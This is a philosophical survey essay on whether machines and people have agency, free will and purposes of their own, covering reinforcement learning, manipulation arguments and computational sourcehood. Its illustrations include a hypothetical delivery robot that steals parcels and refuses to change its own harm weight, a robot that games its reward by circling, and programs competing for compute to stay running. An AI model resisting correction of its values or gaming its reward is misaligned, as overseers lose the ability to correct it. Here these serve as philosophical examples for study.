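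A more specific version of this idea is based on how a system learns. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system such as a spam filter learns from examples labelled with the right answers. Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which is enough for agency on Fred Dretske's earlier account. Butlin thinks that only reinforcement learning gives a system goals, because the system learns to exploit the effects of its outputs on its later inputs. A spam filter's training doesn't depend on how its verdict on one message affects the messages it receives later.

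A criterion based on history excludes rocks and silly goals without relying on an observer's interests, but it allows two identical machines to differ in agency. One fork machine might learn the values 1.0 and 0.6 from experience, while a programmer types the same values into another. Both would make the same turns through the same internal process. If only the first has goals, having a goal makes no difference to what a machine does now. Virgo and colleagues suggest using history more modestly, to help choose between readings that fit a system equally well.

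The remedies give different verdicts on the standard cases:

| System | Would its policy change if its actions had different results? | Did it learn from the results of its actions? | Does it predict results before acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Only if engineers redesign it | No | No |
| Bacterium | Mainly through evolution | Mainly through evolution | No |
| Spam filter | Only if engineers retrain it | No | No |
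| Model-free fork machine | Yes, gradually | Yes | No |
| Chess program with hand-written rules and a search | Yes, if someone updates its rules | No | Yes |

The criteria therefore measure different abilities, and a system can have some without others. *Agency from a causal perspective* also treats some aspects of agency as matters of degree, including how many actions a system can take and how much those actions influence. A thermostat can only control a heater, while a language model with millions of users may have a large influence through text alone.

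### Is frame-dependent agency real?

Agency could depend on a frame of reference, as velocity does, and still be a fact about the world once we specify the frame. If a passenger walks forward on a train moving at 100 km/h, her speed might be 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and both figures are correct.

The comparison with velocity is limited because physics has exact rules for converting velocities between frames and identifies quantities on which all frames agree, while Abel and colleagues do not yet have an equivalent for agency. Frame dependence also matters more in deciding whether someone is guilty, since a court could not reasonably find that a defendant chose to steal relative to one frame but not another.

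We can reduce the arbitrariness by considering only frames that help predict the system and checking whether they agree. We might draw the tea drinker's boundary at her skin or include her glasses, and study how she adapts over minutes or over years. Any of these frames that predicts her well will probably describe her as wanting things and choosing between drinks. A thermostat is an agent by some useful standards and a simple switch by others. The rock is an agent only in frames that don't help predict what it does. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle for selecting frames, but don't endorse it over others.

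List offers a way to combine the intentional stance with realism. On an interpretivist reading of Dennett, to be an agent is just to be a system that we can explain well as an agent. On the realist reading that List describes, good explanations are evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, so a system can be an agent before anyone tries to explain it. This evidence is fallible, since an observer might explain a machine well as a chooser when it is acting from habit.

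### Machines that learn and plan

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement-learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Systems that use a model of the environment to search ahead can also do what Butlin thinks we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

The fork machine shows why searching ahead might matter. Suppose a planner's model predicts that the door will be shut, and this prediction helps cause the planner to turn left. A model-free machine may have learned to turn left because the door was often shut, but its stored value does not represent the shut door that makes the turn sensible.

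*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets the threshold higher, defining agency as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. This definition excludes the model-free machine. It fits the idea of policy selection as comparing expected results, and McCarthy's distinction between a program that compares moves and one that looks them up. But if agency requires using this ability and not just having it, the definition would also deny agency to animals when they act from habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some beings seem to be genuine agents without being capable of intentional action. It may be better to say that animals acting from habit are still agents but are not choosing.

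### List's explanatory test

List extends his argument about people to machines. The test is whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a machine as an agent with alternatives and control over its actions. He does not require the machine to contain any particular mechanism.

We test for causal control in the same way, by asking whether the machine's actions vary systematically with its goals and representations, or whether only its low-level algorithm explains them. List attributes any resulting free will to the whole system rather than to the computer that runs it, just as we attribute free will to a person rather than to her brain. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example of a whole with a goal that its parts lack. In actor-critic learning, one component learns to choose actions that a second component rates highly, and the second learns to rate them accurately. Neither directly maximises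 the reward, but together they behave like a single agent that does.

Critics object to applying this test to language models because a model may answer the same question differently when it is reworded, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. List replies that internal representations could develop because they help a model predict text. He cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and dates. This is evidence that the models have something like a map, but a system needs more than that to have goals.

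List has made his test easier to pass. In a 2024 version of the paper, he required the agential explanation to be "explanatorily indispensable". By 2025, it only had to be better than the alternatives. In both versions, he denies free will to a thermostat and a chess computer because we can explain them without mentioning choice. For example, we can explain the chess computer as a deterministic system with a function that assigns a next position to every position.

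This is a weak reason to exclude the chess computer. Any deterministic system has such a function, including a person in a deterministic world. Nobody could write out the chess function as a table, so in practice we specify it by saying that the program searches possible moves and plays the one it scores highest. List acknowledges a version of this objection in a footnote. If we need the program's objective to define the function, we may not have eliminated choice from the explanation.

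List adds that if a machine is too complex for us to explain without treating it as an agent, we have the same grounds for attributing free will to it as to people. But what is too complex depends on who is explaining. If neuroscientists could one day predict people's behavior in detail from their neurons, the agential explanation might no longer be the best one for some purposes, and it would be strange if people lost their free will because of this. The realist reading avoids this conclusion by treating the explanation only as evidence of free will, but then a machine's complexity alone cannot show that it chooses.

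### Do language-model agents pass?

The philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela argued in 2025 that some AI systems already have what he calls "functional free will". Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* reprints the abstract of his paper, *Artificial intelligence and free will*, which combines Dennett's intentional stance with List's three conditions. A system has functional free will if we can't understand and predict its behaviour without attributing goals, alternatives and guiding intentions to it. Martela does not claim that such systems are conscious or that their intentions change the course of physical events.

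Martela gives two examples and argues that attributing goals and choices is the only viable way to explain either of them. One is Voyager, a 2023 system that plays the video game Minecraft using a language model. The model proposes tasks, writes code to carry them out and revises the code when it fails. Voyager keeps the code that works for later use. The other is Spitenik, a fictitious assassin drone.

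Voyager is reasonable evidence that the intentional stance is useful. Someone who knows that Voyager is trying to make an iron pickaxe can predict that it will look for iron, without knowing anything about the language model's billions of parameters. But calling the stance the "only viable" one is too strong, because a programmer can also explain Voyager from the design stance, by describing how its components propose, test and store code. Neither explanation will predict every move. The drone example adds little evidence, because its author decides how the drone behaves.

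Even if we can predict what Voyager will do by attributing beliefs and goals to it, we still don't know how it picks a task. Its language model might compare several tasks by their expected results, or it might produce whichever task most resembles its training data in that situation. Only the first is the kind of policy selection that choosing requires. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the consequences or look inside the system, as with habits in people.

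*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that List's conditions describe only "functional autonomy". It reserves "robust free will" for beings that can revise their ultimate ends in light of what they value, and argues that this requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. By this standard, no current machine would qualify. In support, the paper cites a 2015 study by Joshua Shepherd, in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious.

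Such studies show how people use the term, which matters to List because he claims to capture the ordinary idea, but they do not show that choosing requires consciousness. List regards the two as conceptually separate, since a system could control its actions without experiencing anything, and vice versa. Requiring that an agent be able to revise its ends also raises the question of whether a machine's purposes are its own. Testing whether the machine chooses does not answer that question.

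The critique also warns that companies could avoid accountability by blaming their systems. Martela says that moral responsibility may move from developers to the machines, though he accepts that free will is not sufficient for responsibility. List's account gives companies less of an excuse, because he holds that responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thinking, which most animals lack even if they choose freely. A company could therefore build a machine with free will in his sense and still be answerable for what it does, as an owner can be for a dog.

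## When is a choice the agent's own?

A company is answerable for its machine's choices partly because the company set the machine's goals. The fork machine compares its options well, but a designer supplied the rewards it uses to compare them. People are in a similar position, since the tea drinker never chose to like tea or to mind sleeping badly. An agent can therefore select policies well without having chosen the values that guide the selection. Many philosophers think free will also requires sourcehood, which means being the origin of one's action in the sense required for it to be one's own.

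### Pereboom's four cases

The best-known argument that determinism rules out sourcehood starts with a case of manipulation. In Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Professor Plum is about to reason about whether to kill someone named White when a team of neuroscientists presses a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. They know this will lead him to decide to kill White, and he would otherwise have decided against it.

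Plum still meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility. He is often egoistic anyway, he endorses the desire he acts on, the desire is not irresistible, and he would have refrained if his reasons had been different in certain ways. Pereboom imagines that the neuroscientists calculated the smallest dose of egoism that would work, 15 units, and gave Plum exactly that. If Plum had just received a large pay rise, the decision to kill would have taken 16 units, so he would have spared White. Even so, many people think Plum is not responsible for the killing.

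Pereboom then changes where the egoism comes from, in four steps. We can do the same with a learning machine. Suppose a delivery robot finds a parcel that belongs to someone else. It scores taking the parcel as follows, and leaving it scores 0:

Score = gain − w × harm

The weight w is how much the robot's reward function counts harm to others. If the gain is 1 and the harm is 2, a robot with w = 0.6 scores taking the parcel at −0.2 and leaves it. A robot with w = 0.4 scores it at 0.2 and takes it. Both robots respond to reasons, because the second would also leave the parcel if the harm rose to 3.

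| Case | Source of Plum's egoism | Source of the robot's w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he reasons | An engineer lowers w from 0.6 just before the robot decides |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | A designer set w at the start, foreseeing the theft |
| 3 | His community trained him to be egoistic | Trainers rewarded fast deliveries and rarely penalised harm |
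| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world | Variation and selection among programs that nobody designed |

Cohen, in *The Manipulation Argument, At the Very Least, Undermines Classical Compatibilism*, sets out the reasoning in numbered premises, which come down to this:

1. Plum is not responsible in Case 1.
2. No difference between the four cases affects his responsibility.
3. So Plum is not responsible in Case 4, and compatibilism is false.

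Pereboom adds that the best explanation of Plum's innocence in all four cases is that factors beyond his control determine his decision.

The robot example gives some support to the second premise, because the robot performs the same calculation in every case. It gives less support to the first, because few people would hold a delivery robot responsible to begin with. An ordinary person is in Case 4, whereas an ordinary machine that learns from rewards is in Case 2 or Case 3.

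List's agential possibilities do not solve the problem. Suppose the robot uses a softmax policy, so its values leave both actions possible, and an engineer picks a seed that will make it take the parcel. If the seed counts as microscopic detail, then by List's definition the robot could have left the parcel. Its values still affect what it does, but the engineer settled the outcome. Neuroscientists who could rearrange the micro-state of Plum's brain without changing his psychology could settle his choice in the same way. List would have to either accept that this Plum acts freely or add a condition about how his micro-state came about.

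### History, endorsement and revision

A compatibilist can accept that Plum is responsible after all, which philosophers call a hard-line reply, or find a relevant difference between Plum and ordinary people, which they call a soft-line reply. De Marco and Cyr (2024) survey both in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*.

Harry Frankfurt thought that how freely a person acts depends on what he wants and whether he endorses wanting it, not on where these attitudes came from. On this view, a manipulator who installed both a desire and the victim's endorsement of it would leave the victim's freedom intact. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* similarly argues that how a person acquired her values is largely irrelevant to her responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*, manipulation cases also cause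 trouble for the accounts of Susan Wolf and John Martin Fischer, because the victim can apparently meet their conditions too.

Michael McKenna makes the hard line easier to accept by running Pereboom's argument backwards. Someone with an open mind about determinism should begin with Case 4 and be unsure whether Plum is responsible there. If no difference between the cases matters, she should be unsure about Case 1 as well. McKenna also points to people whose values change radically in ways they neither foresee nor control, as some new parents and religious converts report. We don't usually excuse what they do afterwards. Pereboom concedes that his argument is not "rationally coercive", and that a compatibilist who doesn't share his intuitions about the cases need not be irrational.

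The most popular soft-line replies appeal to history. Alfred Mele compares two killers. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young, and freely trained himself to do it wholeheartedly. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's while she slept. She wakes with a desire to kill her neighbour, finds that it fits her values, and acts on it. Chuck and Sally now have similar values and similar abilities to respond to reasons, but many people blame only Chuck. If they are right, responsibility depends partly on how someone became the way they are. One explanation, in De Marco's terms, is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's capacities for control over her mental life.

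In another of Mele's cases, a goddess named Diana creates a zygote, knowing that it will grow into a man named Ernie who will perform a particular action 30 years later. Diana doesn't bypass Ernie's capacities, because he had none when she acted, and afterwards he develops like anyone else in a deterministic world. So a compatibilist who excuses Sally because of her history will probably have to hold Ernie responsible.

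Pereboom also doubts that Plum's history sets him apart from other people. A bad smell, a lost football match or good news about a journal article can affect how people reason, and we still regard the reasoning as theirs. He thinks pressing the neuroscientists' button has the same kind of brief influence. The comparison is imperfect because these everyday influences, unlike the button, do not normally guarantee a murder. But if determinism is true, some combination of earlier influences guarantees every murder.

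Perhaps Plum seems innocent because of the neuroscientists' intentions. Kearns turns this suspicion into a dilemma. If the manipulation removes Plum's responsibility, then he differs from ordinary people, whom nobody has manipulated. If it does not, the argument should work just as well without manipulators. Pereboom answers that the manipulators only help us notice what causal determination involves. In support, philosophers have imagined a woman named Natalie, whose values change in the same way as Sally's, but because of an electromagnetic storm. If Natalie is not responsible, other people's intentions cannot be the whole explanation. But the storm replaces her values overnight, which ordinary causes rarely do, so her case supports the history reply as much as it supports Pereboom.

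On the history reply, learning could be what makes a policy the agent's own. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that an agent comes to own the mechanism behind its actions by learning which behaviour succeeds, and that its designers give up control as it does so. By this standard, the delivery robot owns its policy if it learned the policy from experience, but not if a programmer wrote it. But the designer still chose what would count as success, including how much weight to give to harm.

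A compatibilist might therefore require the power to revise one's goals. But an agent with this power may never use it. Suppose the robot can change w, and judges each possible change by its current values. With w = 0.4, it expects each theft to be worth 0.2. Raising w to 0.6 would make it leave parcels alone, which is worth 0, so it keeps w at 0.4. A robot with w = 0.6 expects each theft to be worth −0.2, so it refuses to lower w. Each robot examines and endorses its goal, but the designer determined that goal by setting w.

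People are better able to revise their values because they have many that conflict. Someone who notices that her ambition is hurting her friends can use her concern for them to weaken the ambition. A robot with a second goal, such as keeping its owners' trust, could find a reason to raise w in the same way. In both cases, the agent did not choose the values that guide the revision. A compatibilist can reply that nobody chose their first standards of evidence either, and we still credit people with the beliefs they reach by reasoning well. This is a good reason to reject the demand that we create ourselves from nothing. Pereboom would accept that people revise their values but deny that this is enough for them to deserve blame.

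Patrick Todd thinks critics of compatibilism need only a weaker premise, that manipulation reduces Ernie's blameworthiness. He argues that if ordinary determinism also reduces blameworthiness, this is a serious problem for compatibilism. Some compatibilists answer that they can accept the reduction, since a person can deserve less blame and still deserve some.

Todd also imagines that God creates a deterministic world, knowing that Ernie will commit a murder in it, and then blames Ernie. God's blame seems wrong, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie is not to blame. His critics suggest that God was too involved in the murder to be entitled to complain. Similarly, a company might not be entitled to blame a robot for following the reward function the company gave it, whether or not anyone else could.

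### If a prediction has to include you

If someone could calculate a person's choices without taking her thoughts into account, she would have another reason to doubt that the choices came from her. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility gives us reason to think that such a calculation may be impossible. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to work through essentially every step.

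Many processes are reducible, meaning that a shortcut can predict them. Astronomers can predict the orbit of a gas planet with Kepler's laws and ignore its molecules. The baker's map is also reducible, because its thousandth turn is the thousandth binary digit of x. Wolfram suspects that no such shortcut exists for the brain, and that this is why people seem free. The computer scientist Seth Lloyd similarly argued that any general method for predicting what decision-makers will choose must sometimes take longer than they do.

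Selmer Bringsjord objected that Wolfram had explained only why the will seems free, not whether it is. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) try to get closer to an account of actual freedom with an idea they call computational sourcehood. They imagine a cook named John, who sometimes remembers his late Canadian wife in the morning and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Overnight, scientists scan his apartment and everything in it, including his brain, then run a perfect simulation on a computer locked in a safe.

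Krumm and Müller ask whether a simulation that predicts John's choice has to contain something equivalent to his memory of his wife. They think it makes no difference when the simulation finishes. If every successful simulation has to go through John's thoughts, the prediction does not bypass him. But if a completely different calculation could produce the same answer, he might reasonably worry that his thoughts were not really the source of his choice.

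To make this exact, they treat John as a Turing machine, an idealised computer, called T. Its input x describes John's brain and apartment the night before. A universal Turing machine U can reproduce the output of any other machine from a description of that machine, pₜ:

U(pₜ, x) = T(x)

Roughly, a machine T is the source of its outputs if every universal machine that reproduces them passes, for most inputs, through copies of T's successive states. The copying may take any amount of time. Krumm and Müller conjecture that a large class of machines has this property but have not proved it.

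They do show that a standard textbook universal machine works this way. It keeps a record of T's internal state and memory, looks up the rule that applies, updates the record and repeats. Anyone who knows the format can read T's history from the record. The conjecture, however, covers every possible universal machine, including very strange ones.

It also needs exceptions. Suppose T calculates an enormous prime number, ignores the result and stops without any output. A universal machine that recognises T can skip the calculation. People may sometimes resemble T. When someone agonises over a decision that habit has already settled, a predictor could leave out the agonising.

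It is hard to define what it means for U to contain a copy of T's states. If any computable method of extracting them is allowed, a machine that only counts upwards contains a copy of any machine's states, because the extraction method can read the number t and then run T for t steps itself. Requiring the method to be fast does not exclude this trick. Requiring it to be simple seems to exclude too much, because a universal machine could go through all of T's steps while encrypting every part of T's memory that it was not using, and no simple method would recover the states. Krumm and Müller's argument for this point is informal.

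The final proposal is that extraction should preserve structure, so that similar states of T correspond to similar states of U. This appears to rule out the counting machine, but the proposal lacks a satisfactory definition of "similar". The conjecture therefore has no exact statement, as well as no proof.

With a proof, John would have a good reply to anyone who thinks predictability makes his thoughts irrelevant. Krumm and Müller suggest identifying John with the pattern of thoughts and emotions in his brain rather than the matter that carries it. On this view, the safe contains another instance of the same pattern, so John still produces the answer.

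But being impossible to bypass doesn't make something responsible. Plum's egoistic reasoning might be impossible to bypass in all four of Pereboom's cases, including the one where neuroscientists induced it a moment earlier. A storm might also be impossible to predict without simulating it in detail, but we don't hold storms responsible for the damage they do. Responsibility also doesn't seem to require computational sourcehood. If someone's honesty were so simple and reliable that a short rule could reproduce everything she does with other people's money, we would not give her less credit than someone whose honesty depended on a long, intricate calculation.

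### Does chance help?

Libertarians trace Plum's problem to determinism, so they hope that the right kind of indeterminism would make a choice the agent's own. *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (Briegel, 2018) offers a physical model of how this could work, called projective simulation. Its agent stores past experience as short episodes, or "clips", of what it perceived and did. A perception activates a related clip, which activates another with a certain probability. This random walk through memory continues until it reaches a clip with a feature that triggers an action.

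Learning changes the walk by raising the probability of the jumps that led to a rewarded action. Räz describes a game in which an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the agent has to block the attacker by moving the same way. The arrows mean nothing to the agent at first. In a simple version, both moves start with a weight of 1, and each successful block adds 1 to the weight of that move. After three successes with the same arrow, the agent responds to it correctly with probability 4/5.

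The agent can also create clips by varying and combining old ones, so it may act on an episode that never happened. Briegel thinks this gives it a primitive form of creativity and freedom. Because recalling an episode does not immediately cause movement, the agent is free from reacting to whatever is in front of it. Random variation frees it from repeating its past. Briegel accepts that "random action is not the same as free action", but argues that the effect of chance depends on where it occurs. In projective simulation, as in Hills's account of memory search, chance affects what the agent considers before it acts.

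Räz points out that this model could also run in a deterministic world. As with the fork machine, pseudo-random numbers would be enough. If projective simulation makes an agent free, it is hard to see why replacing these numbers with quantum events would make the agent any freer.

Genuine chance also brings in the luck objection. Suppose someone has made a mistake at work and two responses come to mind equally often, admitting it and blaming a colleague. Her values lead her to act on the first idea 90% of the time it occurs to her and on the second 10% of the time. Otherwise, she keeps thinking. The probability that she ends up blaming her colleague is:

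(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

Her values have reduced the probability from 50% to 10%, so they influence her choice. But imagine two copies of her with the same values, memories and physical past. One admits the mistake and the other blames the colleague. Nothing about either of them explains the difference, so it seems unfair to blame only the second.

Pereboom's version is the disappearing agent objection. Caruso's *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* lists it among Pereboom's main arguments. If everything about an agent leaves her decision open, she does not seem to settle which decision occurs. Some libertarians answer that the agent herself causes the decision, and that this is more than her beliefs and desires causing it. Pereboom thinks such a power might provide the missing control but does not fit our best physical theories.

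Adding chance to a manipulation case does not make the victim responsible either. De Marco and Cyr adapt one of Mele's cases, in which manipulators change a kind woman named Paru much as they changed Sally. Until the last moment, Paru might kill one neighbour, kill his twin or faint. She kills the first neighbour, but could have done otherwise given the same past and laws of nature. Most people would still hesitate to blame her. This is a problem for libertarians who think that having such alternatives is enough for responsibility.

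The geneticist Kevin Mitchell (2025) gives the agent a more active role. He holds that physics leaves the future partly open and that agents make use of this indeterminacy. He says they also adjust how they decide, for example by trying more varied options when familiar ones stop working.

The softmax temperature is a simple model of such tuning. Suppose turning right at the fork would hurt someone. With the machine's original values, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces the probability of turning right from 12% to 0.03%, and raising it to 1 increases the probability to 40%. An agent that can adjust its temperature controls how much depends on each random draw, though not the result of the draw. People have similar control when they choose whether to sleep on a decision or make it while drunk. We often blame someone for taking a risk, even though luck determines whether it causes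 harm.

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky and the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder both deny that indeterminacy can make anyone free. Sapolsky traces each action to the state of the brain, and that state to hormones, upbringing, genes and culture that the person did not choose. He argues that quantum randomness is unlikely to affect behaviour, and that if it did, it would make people erratic instead of free. Hossenfelder holds that the laws of physics fix the future apart from random quantum events, which nobody can influence.

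Mitchell may be right that microscopic randomness affects human choices, which is a scientific question. But the sceptics' objection also applies to the tuning of temperature. If the agent's existing character made her choose a low or high temperature, Sapolsky will ask where that character came from, and if chance did, the luck objection returns. Mitchell can reply that an agent who adjusts how she decides in response to reasons has all the control anyone could want. A compatibilist could give the same reply, because it does not depend on indeterminism.

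### Purposes from outside

We can also ask whose purposes current AI systems serve. In the summary *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) argues that AI agents and organisms both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but of fundamentally different kinds. Organisms have purposes of their own, while AI agents currently act for purposes that come from outside. Shea thinks an AI system's purposes come from outside even when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

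*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its standards of success are its own. Reinforcement learning shows why this distinction is plausible. A reinforcement learner evaluates its behaviour as it interacts with its surroundings, but its standards come from a reward function that someone else defined.

Organisms did not choose their standards either. Evolution gave animals hunger and pain, so a purpose is not external merely because it came from outside the agent. Perhaps it matters whom the purpose serves. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) contrasts organisms, which natural selection shapes to survive and reproduce, with technologies, which people select for their usefulness. *Interrogating artificial agency* describes a related biological view that a system's goals are its own because they help keep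 it alive.

Tying purposes to staying alive explains why a plant has purposes and a hammer does not, but it gives odd results for goals that don't serve the agent's own survival. Breeders selected sheepdogs for their usefulness to farmers, yet a sheepdog still seems to herd for purposes of its own. A honeybee may die stinging an intruder to protect its colony. People fast, take vows of celibacy and sometimes die for a cause, and we tend to regard these as their most personal choices. The need to stay alive may explain how purposes first arose without determining which of an agent's purposes are its own.

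Upbringing suggests a different test. Suppose parents raise their daughter to take over the family farm. At first the purpose is mainly theirs. It becomes hers if she later considers other lives, could give up the farm, and keeps it because she values it. By this test, an imposed purpose can become an agent's own if the agent endorses it and is able to revise it. The agent need not be alive, so a machine might pass. The delivery robot remains a problem, since it might endorse its weight on harm only because a designer set that weight.

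Unintended goals are harder to classify. Suppose a designer rewards the delivery robot for movement, hoping that it will deliver more parcels, and it learns to drive in circles. Nobody wanted this, so it is odd to say that someone imposed the purpose of circling. But that doesn't make circling the robot's own purpose in the way that eating is a dog's. Circling does nothing to maintain the robot, and the robot may have no other goals that would give it a reason to question circling. If so, Shea has good reason to deny that the robot has purposes of its own, though "imposed from outside" doesn't quite describe its goal.

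Shea does not think that only living things could ever have their own purposes. AI systems could develop in that direction, and he sees tiny hints of it already. A plausible example would be programs that competed for computing power and survived only if they obtained enough of it, since their goals would help keep them running. Shea points out that developers can instead make AI systems more powerful as tools, leaving organisms as the only source of purposes.

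Shea's distinction does not settle when an agent is responsible. Plum is a living organism in all four of Pereboom's cases, so he has purposes of his own in Shea's sense even when neuroscientists have just changed how he reasons about them.
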